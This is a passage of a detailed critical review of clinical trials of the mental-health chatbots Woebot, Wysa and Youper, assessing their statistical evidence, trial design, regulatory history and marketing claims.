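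This trial's findings on depression bear most directly on the 2017 result. PHQ-8 scores fell by 1.6 points with W-SUDs and by 1.7 on the waiting list. Prochaska and colleagues suggest that participants had milder symptoms than in earlier studies, or that the gradual reopening of services during the pandemic lifted everyone's mood. But 46% of participants had at least moderate depression symptoms, so many had room to improve. Based on the published standard errors, the largest plausible advantage for Woebot is about 1.6 points, less than the 2.5 points Fitzpatrick and colleagues found among students. The trial is therefore evidence against an effect of that size in this group.

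The same team then ran a larger trial with a somewhat harder comparison. *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults* (Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. According to the registry entry, as republished by Syfrah (2021), 258 people took part between November 2022 and August 2023. The control group received weekly fact sheets on alcohol, drugs and addiction, taken from US government health websites.

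*A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, CED Clinic's summary of the resulting journal paper, reports a significantly larger reduction in use occasions with W-SUDs among the 202 people analysed, but notes that the paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. This is the second positive result on the same outcome, which makes the finding more believable. A comparison with emailed fact sheets, like the 2017 comparison with an ebook, can't show which part of the package helped, so it is not enough to support CED Clinic's suggestion that the chatbot itself made the difference, "not just digital engagement".

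### Adolescents and the non-inferiority claim

Robinson, Williams and colleagues compared Woebot with clinician-led treatment in 141 adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had come to a children's hospital for help with depression or anxiety. For four weeks, 71 had W-GenZD, a version of Woebot for teenagers, and 70 had a CBT skills group. The group met by video for four one-hour sessions with a licensed clinician, who taught relaxation, accepting feelings, challenging negative thoughts and problem-solving. The researchers concluded in a poster that Woebot was "non-inferior" to the group in reducing depression.

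To claim non-inferiority, researchers must decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still count as good enough, an amount called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments, and the claim succeeds only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial can easily do that even when one treatment is useless.

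Readers can't judge the claim without knowing the margin. Suppose the margin were 2 points on the PHQ-8, the standard deviation were 5, and about 53 adolescents in each group supplied final scores. The confidence interval would extend about 1.9 points either side of the observed difference. If the two groups did equally well, Woebot would just pass, because the data would rule out its being more than 1.9 points worse. If Woebot did half a point worse than the skills group, the interval would reach 2.4 points and the claim would fail. With a margin of 3 points, the same result would pass.

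The poster's text gives neither the margin nor the interval. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* also notes that the trial's report included no effect size or significance testing.

Missing data are a bigger worry in this kind of trial than in most. Dropout and half-hearted participation tend to make two groups look alike, which usually counts against the new treatment but can help it succeed when similar results are the goal. The poster's analysis is labelled intention-to-treat but includes only adolescents with depression scores at the end of treatment. Its satisfaction results cover 52 Woebot users and 55 members of the skills group, so perhaps a quarter of the participants had stopped answering by then.

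The comparison treatment also has to work, or matching it isn't evidence that the chatbot works. CBT is well supported by evidence, but four group sessions are a short course, and nobody knows how much they helped these adolescents. Both groups would probably have improved somewhat anyway through regression to the mean. A third group on a waiting list would have shown how much of the improvement the treatments caused, though making distressed teenagers wait would have been hard to justify.

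Researchers also telephoned parents every two weeks to check on safety, and hospital clinicians had assessed the adolescents beforehand. According to the poster, W-GenZD does not replace clinical care. If the full analysis confirms the claim, it would support offering Woebot to teenagers whom a hospital has already assessed and is monitoring, but it would not show that the app can replace individual therapy.

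### Woebot as the comparison app in a tinnitus trial

The most favourable later result on depression comes from a trial that used Woebot as a comparison. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, Jackson, Yeates and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with tinnitus, a persistent ringing or other sound in the ears, do better with a chatbot designed for the condition than with a general-purpose one. They randomly assigned 108 adults to Tinnibot (a CBT chatbot for tinnitus), Woebot or a waiting list for eight weeks. Each group had 36 people, one of whom withdrew. The researchers worked at Leeds Trinity University and declared no conflicts of interest.

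| Group | PHQ-9, start | PHQ-9, end | GAD-7, start | GAD-7, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 9.29 | 9.64 | 8.46 | 9.17 |
| Woebot | 10.03 | 8.06 | 8.82 | 7.35 |
| Tinnibot | 11.97 | 8.88 | 10.94 | 8.44 |

Changes in depression and anxiety differed significantly across the three groups. Jackson and colleagues tested each group's change separately but did not compare Woebot directly with the waiting list. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that Woebot users improved by about 2.3 points more than the waiting list on depression (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 4.0) and about 2.2 points more on anxiety. The depression figure is close to the one from 2017, and this time the researchers had no stake in the company.

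Woebot also lowered tinnitus distress scores by 7 points on a 100-point scale. Tinnibot lowered them by 13 points, and the researchers considered only Tinnibot's reduction clinically meaningful.

Still, the trial was small, participants knew what they were getting, and the comparison was with no treatment. The researchers measured six outcomes and had not registered the trial in advance. They did not record how much anyone used the apps, so readers can't check whether the people who improved were the ones talking to Woebot. The paper also has some discrepancies, including a test on the Woebot group that implies 39 people, although the group never had more than 36.

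### The generative version

Woebot was a scripted chatbot in all these trials. In October 2023 the company tested a version in which a large language model wrote some of the replies. Campellone and colleagues assigned 81 adults to this version and 79 to a rules-based one for two weeks. This is a better comparison than an ebook or a waiting list for testing what the language model adds, because both groups had the same features, exercises and character to talk to. The researchers also tried to keep participants from knowing which version they had.

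The blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66% of participants guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone chose one of the two versions, about two-thirds of each group guessed the generative one, so their guesses were no better than chance.

The company put software between users and the model. One classifier checked each typed message for signs that users intended to harm themselves or someone else. It kept any such message from the model and offered helplines. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the model's instructions. The prompt forbade diagnosis, medical advice and offensive language, and other software checked each reply before the user saw it.

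After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke these rules. They marked four as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, sent to a user who had written a little Spanish. In the fourth, the app suggested to a user who reported feeling hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The definition of a failure was narrow enough to allow this reply, which is harmless to most people but bad to send to someone with a drinking problem. There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers attributed no adverse events to the app.

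Zero failures in 2,207 replies is a good result, but it doesn't show that failures are very rare. If the replies were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 700, and a popular app would send 700 replies in minutes. Replies to the same person are not independent, and only 81 people had the generative version, so the true rate could be higher still. The researchers excluded anyone with a suicide attempt in the past year or current suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so the trial hardly tested the riskiest conversations. The classifier for dangerous messages flagged messages from about a fifth of users in the generative group, but the paper doesn't report how many dangerous messages it missed.

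The versions differed most clearly in how accurately they summarised users' problems. Users agreed with the generative version's summary 98% of the time, against 69% for the rules-based version. Misunderstanding had been the main complaint about Woebot in 2017, yet users were about equally satisfied with both versions and reported the same bond with each after two weeks (3.9 out of 5).

The trial did not measure whether either version reduced depression or anxiety. The researchers, all company employees, did not recruit enough people to test differences between the groups. The language model was text-davinci-003, which is now several generations old, so the findings are better evidence about the method of adding checks around a model than about how a current model would behave.

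### WB001 and its pivotal trials

Woebot Health also wanted to sell a version as a medical treatment. WB001 was an eight-week programme for postpartum depression that combined CBT with parts of interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on relationships and changes of role. According to HLTH, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a breakthrough device designation in 2021. This designation is for devices that might treat a serious condition better than existing options, and it gives the company closer contact with the agency and faster review. It does not mean that the FDA has found the device effective or authorised it for sale.

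For that, the company needed a pivotal trial, the main study a manufacturer submits as evidence to a regulator. It registered one as NCT04576754, titled *Pivotal Test* (Woebot Health), and ran it from November 2020 to August 2021 with 83 women. Its design was better than that of any earlier test of Woebot. The women had to be in a major depressive episode that began around the birth, confirmed in a structured interview, with mild to moderate symptoms. The control group also had an interactive phone app, which offered educational material but no CBT or conversation.

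Woebot Health registered the trial as double-blind, meaning that neither the women nor their assessors were to know who had which app. The main outcome was depression after eight weeks, rated by an interviewer on the Hamilton scale. This design addressed several weaknesses of the 2017 trial. A better result than this control's would have shown that the chatbot offered more than the attention and novelty of a new app, though 83 women would be enough to detect only a fairly large effect.

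The registry lists the trial as completed but shows no results. In 2026, Ajayi and colleagues reviewed earlier trials of Woebot in postpartum women and cited only the Stanford one, although Robinson, who had long worked at the company, was a co-author. The results may have been disappointing, or the company may have changed its plans or kept the data for its dealings with the FDA. The published evidence therefore lacks the trial that would have been most informative. The company registered a second pivotal trial, NCT05551195, also planned as double-blind, but it is unclear whether it was completed.

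Missing results also make it hard to check the often repeated count of 14 randomised trials of Woebot. Papers, posters and registry entries account for ten completed trials: the 2017 student trial, the comparison with ELIZA, two trials with new mothers, two on substance use, the completed WB001 trial, one with adolescents, one with people with tinnitus, and one of the generative version. Syfrah also lists a 20-person pilot comparing W-SUDs with educational material. That pilot and the second WB001 trial would bring the total to 12 if both randomised people and finished. The company may have run others, so 14 could be right, but public records don't clearly support it, and the count doesn't show how many trials found that Woebot relieves depression.

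### Why the app closed

In April 2025 Woebot Health told its users by email that it would retire the app on 30 June. They could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July, according to HLTH. The company had raised $90 million in a single funding round in 2021 and had since made agreements with health providers, including a three-year partnership in 2023 with Akron Children's, a paediatric healthcare system in Ohio.

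Darcy told Aguilar, a reporter at the health news site STAT, that the app shut down because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. Those requirements were already a problem for the scripted chatbot. Language models added another problem because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on them, so the company could have spent heavily on a trial without knowing whether the agency would accept it.

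There is no reason to doubt that this was a major factor, but it is the founder's own account, and the trials suggest another problem. The FDA would have wanted convincing evidence that Woebot works before authorising it as a treatment for depression. Eight years after the student trial, the company had not published a stronger result on depression than that trial's, and better guidance on language models would not have changed that.

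Woebot Health continued after the closure. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product, and this time they intend to build something the FDA does not regulate.

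## Wysa: app users, people with chronic illness and an NHS waiting list

Wysa is still on sale, and NHS services in England offer it to patients, but it has fewer published randomised trials than Woebot had. The research began with people who had downloaded the app themselves. In a later Canadian trial, people with arthritis or diabetes who used Wysa improved more than people who received nothing. A study meant to settle whether Wysa helps NHS patients enrolled only 76 of the 480 it planned.

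### Heavy and light users

Inkster and colleagues examined data from people who downloaded Wysa from the Google Play store and used it in the summer of 2017. The researchers did not recruit these users or assign them to any treatment. The study covered 129 people who had given the worst possible answers to the first two PHQ-9 questions and filled in the questionnaire again at least two weeks later. The researchers classed the 108 who had opened the app at least once between the two questionnaires as "high users" and the other 21 as "low users". One visit was enough to count as high use, but 90 of the 108 used the app on more than four days, counting the questionnaire days.

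| Group | People | PHQ-9, first | PHQ-9, second | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 108 | 18.92 | 13.07 | 5.84 |
| Light users | 21 | 19.86 | 16.33 | 3.52 |

Heavy users improved by 2.3 points more than light users, which is close to Woebot's 2.5-point lead over the ebook in 2017. Inkster and colleagues report a P value of 0.03, but their published test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that light users did better. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that heavy users would do better, but its P value isn't directly comparable with those from other trials. The difference is also very imprecise because there were only 21 light users. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4 points in favour of heavy use to 0.7 points against it.

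The result weakened when the researchers included people with slightly milder answers to the first two questions. The P value rose to 0.06 at the next cutoff and 0.09 at the one after, although adding people normally makes a real effect easier to detect. Wysa may work best for people with more severe symptoms, as Inkster and colleagues suggest, but the same pattern would appear if the original result were partly due to chance.

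Even a precisely measured difference would not show that Wysa caused it, because people who are getting better may use an app more. Depression takes away energy and interest, so someone who is starting to get over a break-up may feel more able to open an app and try an exercise than someone who is getting worse.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 100 people download an app that has no effect. Over two weeks, half of them improve by 8 points and half by 2. Of the 50 who improve by 8 points, 45 open the app between questionnaires, compared with 35 of the other 50. The 80 heavy users then improve by 5.4 points on average and the 20 light users by 3.5, which is close to the real figures.

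More free time, more determination to get better, or a therapist who encourages practice could also cause both heavier use and faster recovery. Inkster and colleagues had no data on their users' age, sex or other treatment, so they could not adjust for any of these differences. A third of the heavy users never completed an exercise in the app, which makes it less clear what their extra use consisted of.

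There is some evidence that low mood reduces app use. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App* cites a review of 208 studies of digital mental health programmes, 19 of which compared symptom severity with recorded use. Most of the 19 found that people with worse symptoms used the programmes less, though other reviews have had mixed results. *Adherence, Acceptability, and Sexual Health Outcomes of the Odeya App–Based Intervention* reports a trial of an app for women with endometriosis, in which participants with more anxiety and depression recorded their symptoms less and dropped out more.

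Wysa's users fit this pattern less well. *AI-Led Mental Health Support (Wysa) for Health Care Workers During COVID-19* reports that staff who probably had depression used the app about as much as those who probably didn't. But that evaluation used only two questions to screen for depression. All these studies also looked at how ill people were, not whether they used an app more as they recovered, which is harder to observe.

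How much people use an app can still matter. *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms* examined this more carefully in 298 people with mild symptoms who used a CBT app in a trial. The researchers adjusted for factors that changed during the trial and could affect both mood and use. People who completed many lessons early on scored about 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-9 at week 6 than people who completed few throughout. This is decent evidence that doing the lessons helped, although researchers can only adjust for what they measure. The link is inconsistent across the wider literature. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* counts 8 significant associations between activity in an app and improvement, and 34 non-significant ones.

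Other Wysa studies share the 2018 study's weakness, and some have an additional problem. *A Digital Mental Health Intervention in an Orthopedic Setting* followed patients with joint or muscle problems who also had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Anxiety fell by 4.2 points more among heavy users than among light users (confidence interval 0.2 to 8.1), on a scale where one standard deviation is 10 points. The difference for depression was not significant.

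These patients could also message human coaches, according to *Digital Mental Health Intervention Plus Usual Care Compared With Usual Care Only*, which later compared them with patients who had different care. *Behavioral Mechanisms That Mediate Mental and Physical Health Improvements*, a pilot study of a version for chronic pain, also included coaches. None of the three studies can show what the automated chatbot does by itself.

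A much larger study, *Understanding Digital Mental Health Needs and Usage*, measured changes in depression in 2,061 Wysa users during the pandemic. The large sample makes the estimate of the average change very precise, but the study had no comparison group. It also included only people who filled in a second questionnaire 14 to 31 days after the first, so it left out anyone who gave up on the app after a week.

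### People with arthritis or diabetes

In *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, MacNeill, Doucet and Luke of the University of New Brunswick avoided the problem of comparing heavy and light users by assigning participants at random. They recruited Canadians aged 19 to 65 with arthritis or diabetes through social media, classified advertisements and patient organisations. They excluded anyone who was seeing a mental health professional, used another digital programme or had recently changed psychiatric medication, so other treatment is unlikely to explain the results.

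One group used Wysa for four weeks. The researchers encouraged participants to talk to the chatbot at least twice a week, sent a weekly reminder and kept them in the analysis however little they used it. The other group received nothing and knew only that the study concerned chronic disease and mental health, not that it involved an app. This was a sensible precaution, since people who know they are missing out on a treatment may feel worse.

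The analysis covered 34 people in each group.

| Questionnaire | Wysa, start | Wysa, week 4 | No treatment, start | No treatment, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 8.65 | 5.26 | 7.82 | 7.56 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 7.44 | 4.74 | 6.09 | 6.56 |
| Perceived stress | 19.00 | 17.06 | 17.53 | 17.35 |

Depression scores fell 3.1 points more with Wysa than without it, and anxiety scores fell 3.2 points more. Changes over time differed significantly between the groups for both depression and anxiety (P < 0.001), but not for stress. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 5 points for the difference in depression, so that difference is probably not due to chance.

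However, the Wysa group started with slightly higher scores, and regression to the mean would have brought them down a little more. The final depression scores alone differ by 2.3 points. Adjusting for the starting scores would give a difference between 2.3 and 3.1, still above the 2 points that the NHS researchers treated as meaningful.

This is the best published result for Wysa as a treatment. But the comparison favoured Wysa, because the control group received no attention, reminders or reason to expect improvement. MacNeill and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure a placebo effect, and they recommend that future trials include a placebo or active control. Most participants also had fairly mild symptoms. Those with diabetes in the Wysa group started with an average PHQ-9 score of 6.75, so the trial provides little information about people with serious depression.

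The researchers also analysed only 68 of the 79 people they had randomised. Of the other 11, one turned out to be ineligible and two left the Wysa group in the first week, one because she disliked talking to the chatbot. The researchers excluded the remaining eight because they had missing data, failed the questionnaires' attention checks or had outlying scores.

Attention checks are reasonable in an online study that pays people, but excluding outliers is riskier. If someone's depression got much worse while they were using Wysa, their score could look like an outlier, and readers need to know about such results. Eleven exclusions probably could not have created the whole difference, but they could have made it look larger or more certain than it was.

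Wysa's summary of the trial reports that depression fell by 39% and anxiety by 36%. Both figures are correct, but they are within-group changes. The summary also claims that anxiety fell "7x more" than with usual care, but the control group's anxiety rose by about half a point, so there was no fall to compare with. The equivalent figure for depression, 12 times, is large only because the control group barely changed. The 3-point difference is still a good result.

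### How the NHS trial shrank

Meinert and colleagues studied whether Wysa helps people who are waiting for NHS Talking Therapies, the programme in England that offers CBT, counselling and guided self-help for anxiety and depression. They worked with three services in central and north-west London. One group of patients received a text message with a link to the full version of Wysa, and the control group was to get access 12 weeks later. Two patients went into the Wysa group for every one in the control group. The main outcome was the change in PHQ-9 score after 12 weeks.

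The researchers planned a sample of 480. Staff screened 2,161 patients, ruled out 1,536 and invited the other 625, of whom 99 consented. The researchers randomised 76 and obtained final data from 46, about one in 47 of the patients screened. Of these 46, 30 were in the Wysa group and 16 were in the control group.

Delays caused part of the shortfall. An ethics committee approved the study in May 2022, but a second approval took until October and the funding had a fixed end date, so recruitment lasted four and a half months instead of seven. The services also received about 800 referrals a month instead of the expected 1,100, and saw many patients so quickly that they no longer qualified as waiting. The researchers considered adding more sites, but the funding rules did not allow it.

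The NHS waiting-list trial excluded anyone who scored above 15 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, which ruled out nearly everyone with moderately severe or severe depression. It also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, recent psychosis, a personality disorder, significant cognitive problems or a previous major mental illness. People could not join if they had been under specialist mental health services in the past two years or if Talking Therapies had already failed to help them. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Real-world investigation of the use of a mental health chatbot app* (2023), also lists neurodevelopmental conditions, including autism and ADHD, among the exclusions.

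The researchers considered dropping the score limits to recruit more participants but decided that this would increase the risk to patients. Their caution is understandable, because no clinician takes part in the chatbot's conversations. But with the limits in place, even a successful trial would have supported Wysa only for a fairly narrow group of patients.

### What the NHS trial can rule out

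| Questionnaire | Wysa, start | Wysa, week 12 | Control, start | Control, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 11.9 | 9.28 | 11.0 | 8.41 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 11.3 | 8.98 | 11.9 | 8.19 |

Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, a difference of almost zero. But 46 people are too few to measure the effect accurately, so the true effect may not be zero.

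The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of the changes in each group and n is the number of patients. The paper gives standard deviations only for the scores at the start and end, so estimating s requires an assumption about how closely those scores correlate. If the correlation is 0.5, s is about 6 points in the Wysa group and 4 in the control group. The standard error is then √(36/30 + 16/16), or about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either side of the difference.

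So the data are compatible with Wysa patients improving by anything from 3 points more to 3 points less. Meinert and colleagues get almost the same result by adjusting for starting scores. They estimate that the Wysa group finished 0.28 points worse, with an interval from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. They mistakenly describe this wide interval as "indicating no impact of Wysa", when it means the trial was too imprecise to establish whether Wysa had an effect.

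A benefit of 2 points, the smallest the researchers considered worthwhile, is well inside the interval. If Wysa had that effect, a trial this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. With the planned 393 complete results, the interval would have extended about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, so a difference near zero would have been good evidence against a worthwhile benefit.

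A benefit as large as 4 or 5 points over standard care is unlikely given these results. The 3-point advantage among people with arthritis or diabetes is close to the edge of the interval, so the two trials don't clearly contradict each other. They also tested different things, since the Canadian participants had no other treatment and the London patients did.

For anxiety the picture is a little worse for Wysa. Scores fell by 2.3 points with the app and 3.7 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group finished 1.3 points higher, and the interval runs from 1.2 points better to 3.8 points worse. Taken at face value, it excludes a 2-point benefit. (The paper also gives estimates that adjust for more factors, but their intervals are not centred on the estimates, as they should be, so there is probably a slip somewhere.)

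The anxiety result should be treated with some caution because the groups were not well matched. The services had rated the problems of seven of the 30 Wysa patients as severe or very severe, but none of the 16 control patients'. The Wysa patients had also been on the waiting list for twice as long, an average of 87 days compared with 43. Such differences can easily arise in small groups, especially after 30 people have been lost from the study. The differences might have hidden a benefit, and the authors warn that their estimates could be biased as well as imprecise.

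Two features of the trial would have made a benefit harder to detect even with 480 patients. One is that 12 of the 30 people given Wysa never used it. If the app helps only those who use it, they would have to gain an average of 3.3 points for the whole group to average 2. Excluding the non-users from the analysis would not solve this, because it would again compare keen people with everyone else. An NHS service that offers the app to all its patients also needs to know the average benefit across all of them.

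Every patient in the analysis also had NHS therapy during the 12 weeks, so the trial doesn't show whether Wysa helps people who wait three months with no other support.

### Complaints about the conversation

The 18 people who did use Wysa had a median of 11 sessions and 99 messages, but one person completed 91 sessions and another completed only one. The researchers planned to interview 20 participants about the app. They arranged interviews with 10, and four turned up.

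All four complained that the chatbot's conversation was limited, predictable and repetitive, and that it was inconsistent in recalling what they had told it. This frustrated them, lowered their confidence in the app and led them to use it less. One said they got what they wanted about 30% of the time. They disagreed about its tone. One described the app as free of judgement, while another thought a very vulnerable person could take its replies as sarcastic or critical.

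They were, however, relieved to have some support, trusted the app because it came through the NHS, and found it easy to use. Four volunteers can't represent everyone who received Wysa, and people who never opened the app are probably less likely to agree to an interview about it. Still, the Canadian participants made much the same complaints. They described conversations as unnatural, repetitive or generic, and two felt that the chatbot had not listened to them or respected them. Some were also disappointed that it did not recognise when a bad day was due to physical illness.

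These problems arise partly because Wysa's replies come from fixed scripts, as *Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention [Wysa]*, a study from Singapore, confirms. A person who brings up the same worry every evening will eventually get the same replies.

Wysa can also miss users' complaints. In the 2018 study, its software for detecting objections missed 38% of them, so a user who objected had a fair chance of the app carrying on without responding to the objection. The software was 99.2% accurate overall, but fewer than 2% of messages were objections, so a program that never detected any would have scored about 98%.

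On a page aimed at the NHS, Wysa claims that its product is "proven" to create a bond equivalent to that with a human therapist. The company's study, *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, compared users' ratings of their bond with the chatbot with ratings that other studies had collected from patients in face-to-face therapy. This gives much weaker evidence than assigning similar people to either the chatbot or a therapist. A good rating for the bond also doesn't show that anyone's depression improved.

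### What the NHS researchers concluded

Meinert and colleagues, some of whom have ties to Wysa, write in their abstract that there is "no evidence that Wysa treats depression in this study", and add that the small sample could be the reason. They also conclude that the app cannot yet be considered an alternative to standard psychological therapy.

The paper is more positive elsewhere, calling Wysa "a supportive intervention" with potential for people on waiting lists. The evidence for this is the four interviews, since the questionnaires showed no advantage. Some patients were glad to have the app, but this doesn't establish that it made them less depressed.

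The researchers also suggest that a randomised trial may not be the best way to test digital products, because trials are slow and hard to recruit for. They have a point about speed, since the paper appeared in March 2026, nearly three years after the patients had finished using that version of Wysa. But randomisation did not cause the delays in approval, the fixed funding or the shortage of eligible patients. Without a control group, the researchers might well have credited the app with the 2.6-point fall among Wysa users. A larger trial at more sites would be a better response.

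### Wysa's own NHS study

Wysa has sponsored and paid for another study in NHS Talking Therapies, registered as ISRCTN10327977. The registry entry, *The benefits of using digital technology (the Wysa app and AI chatbot)* (2023), lists the study as completed but contained no results as of July 2026, and Wysa does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The company moved the end of recruitment from December 2023 to June 2025 in several steps and, according to the entry, intended to publish in October 2025. A delay of this length is common and doesn't mean that the results are bad.

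The results would be limited evidence of Wysa's effect in any case, because the study has no randomised control group. The protocol, ISRCTN's *The benefits of adopting WYSA therapeutics*, describes a study of about 100 people at five sites. It tracks patients' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores from referral to discharge, while they also receive their usual NHS care. One hypothesis is that people who use the app more often will improve more. A positive result on this would be open to the same objection as the first study of Wysa users, eight years earlier.

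The study also covers Wysa's CBT programmes, which patients may receive as their treatment, and a tool for referring people to therapy. Its results could be good for one product and poor for another, so readers will need to check which product each result applies to.

### Referral and triage

Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant is a separate chatbot that helps people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. According to NICE's *Information about the technologies*, it checks a person's age and GP location, asks for personal details and has them fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. It then sends a report to the service and flags people whom a professional should review. It offers mindfulness exercises along the way, but its purpose is to collect information before an assessment, so the NHS's use of it for referrals is not evidence that Wysa works as a treatment.

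NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In July 2025 it allowed services to use the referral assistant while more evidence is gathered (NICE, *Resource impact summary report*, 2025). The permission depends on that evidence being collected and on the product having the necessary approvals. NICE deliberately left treatment and diagnosis out of the assessment, so its decision does not endorse Wysa as a therapy for depression.

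The evidence for the referral assistant was thin as well. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, it came from three sets of answers supplied by Wysa, none of which were comparative or came from published research. The company reported that the tool saves 16 to 21 minutes per assessment. The committee was not sure how much time services would save overall, but it considered the risk low because a clinician still assesses the patient. The tool costs no more than £3.90 per referral plus a setup fee, so it would not have to save much time to pay for itself. An app that treats depression needs to meet a different standard, since a patient may rely on it instead of seeking other help.

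Wysa's publicity tends to present its referral assistant and its app together. Williams's *NHS tackles mental health crisis with AI* presents a company announcement that more than 178,000 people had used the referral assistant and more than 61,000 were using the app while waiting for treatment or between sessions. It reports that 27% of app users had a reliable improvement in depression and 36% in anxiety, and that 19% "met clinical recovery criteria". The announcement defines recovery as a reliable improvement on both questionnaires, but a person can improve reliably and still be quite depressed.

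None of these figures comes with a comparison group. The London patients who did not have Wysa also improved, and by just as much.

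## Youper: symptom change in paying subscribers without a control group

In the main study of Youper, Mehta and colleagues analysed the records of 4,517 people who paid for the app in 2020. Their average anxiety and depression scores fell by nearly 3 points in two weeks and then levelled off. The study describes well how paying customers use such an app, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall Youper caused.

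### Who the subscribers were

The participants downloaded Youper between 4 March and 10 July 2020 and paid $44.99 for a year's access. The researchers chose this period because the company made no significant changes to the app during it. Of the 5,943 users who filled in at least one symptom questionnaire, 76% let the researchers use their data. Women made up 82% of the participants, and the average age was 29. About a fifth had not talked to a doctor about their emotional health, and reaching such people is one of the main hopes for these apps.

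The study's main strength is that its participants found the app themselves, used it as much as they liked and were not paid to take part. In the first two weeks they averaged between nine and ten conversations, not far below the 12 check-ins of the students in the 2017 Woebot trial, who were paid and reported to researchers.

Use declined from 6.5 conversations per person in the first week to 2 in the fourth. By week 4, 43% of subscribers were still using the app. Mehta and colleagues call this promising, and it probably is for a program with no human support. They cite a comparison of apps for anxiety and depression in which Youper had the highest ratio of active users to downloads. But these subscribers had already paid for a year's subscription. Non-paying users could try only one exercise, and the study left them out, so it doesn't show how many people who download Youper keep using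 it.

Users also gave the app an average of 4.36 stars out of 5. They rated it at conversation 1.4 on average, so most ratings reflected first impressions.

### One conversation with Youper

Suppose a user opens the app after an argument with a colleague. She picks "annoyed" from a list of emotions and sets its intensity at 75%. She selects work as a contributing factor and types a sentence about the argument. The app might then give her a problem-solving exercise, in which she identifies the problem, sets a goal, thinks of several solutions and chooses one to try. Another time she might get a self-compassion exercise, in which she considers how she would treat a friend in the same position. After the exercise, she again picks an emotion and rates its intensity.

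The researchers counted a conversation as a success if the user ended with a positive emotion or a less intense negative one. Because "angry" is a stronger word than "annoyed", they weighted each word using published ratings of how pleasant and how arousing people find it. A user who is 75% annoyed has an intensity of 383 and one who is 70% angry has 482, so a conversation that moved a user from the first to the second would count as a failure, despite the lower percentage. If the user ended at 30% angry, with an intensity of 207, it would count as a success.

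Across nearly 33,000 conversations, the odds of success were almost 5 to 1, but any decrease counted as success, even from 75% annoyed to 74%. People tend to open such an app when they feel bad, so some would have felt a little better a few minutes later anyway. They also knew the program had just tried to help them. A comparison with users who only rated their mood twice would have shown how much the exercises added.

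### Changes in anxiety and depression

| Questionnaire | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | People with any score | People with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 12.36 | 9.45 | 9.33 | 4,144 | 827 |
| Modified PHQ (depression) | 14.41 | 11.61 | 11.90 | 3,992 | 737 |

Over the first two weeks, the change was d = 0.57 for anxiety and d = 0.46 for depression. Anxiety then stayed about the same, and depression rose by 0.3 points, which is too little to matter. The average subscriber still had moderate depression symptoms after a month.

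Youper's version of the PHQ-9 left out the suicide question, so the study can't show whether suicidal thoughts became more or less common. The replacement question was about restlessness, which is common in anxious people, so the totals are probably somewhat higher than the standard form would have given.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about half of the people in each analysis supplied only one score. The researchers included these people by using a statistical model that estimates their progress from users who kept answering. As in the Woebot trial, this works only if people who stopped answering fared no differently from similar people who continued. Someone who finds an app useless has little reason to keep filling in its questionnaires. If the half who answered again improved by 2.9 points on the GAD-7 and the other half didn't improve at all, the true average fall would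 be about 1.5 points. Many people may also have left because they felt better, in which case the published figure could be too low.

Mehta and colleagues got much the same results when they analysed only people with at least two scores, or only those with all three. This offers limited reassurance, because these analyses also exclude everyone who stopped after one questionnaire. They describe their main analysis as intention-to-treat, but that method is meant to preserve a randomised comparison, and this study had none.

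### Would they have improved anyway?

The authors acknowledge that without a control group they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause of the improvement. But they argue that spontaneous recovery is an unlikely explanation, because their effect sizes are comparable to those in trials where other apps outperformed waiting lists.

This argument doesn't work because it compares Youper's 0.57, a within-group change, with the between-group difference that is the main result of a controlled trial. Youper's figure includes any improvement users would have made without the app, because there is no control group's change to subtract.

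The authors could instead compare Youper's users with only the people who used an app in each trial, and then check how the control groups did. They cite the Woebot trial reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, although its control group was given an ebook rather than put on a waiting list. Depression fell about as much in the Woebot group as among Youper's subscribers, but it did not improve in the ebook group. If depression would also not have improved among Youper's subscribers without the app, then the app caused most of their improvement. But anxiety fell more in the ebook group than in the Woebot group. By the same reasoning, much of the improvement in anxiety, which was Youper's larger effect, would have happened without the app.

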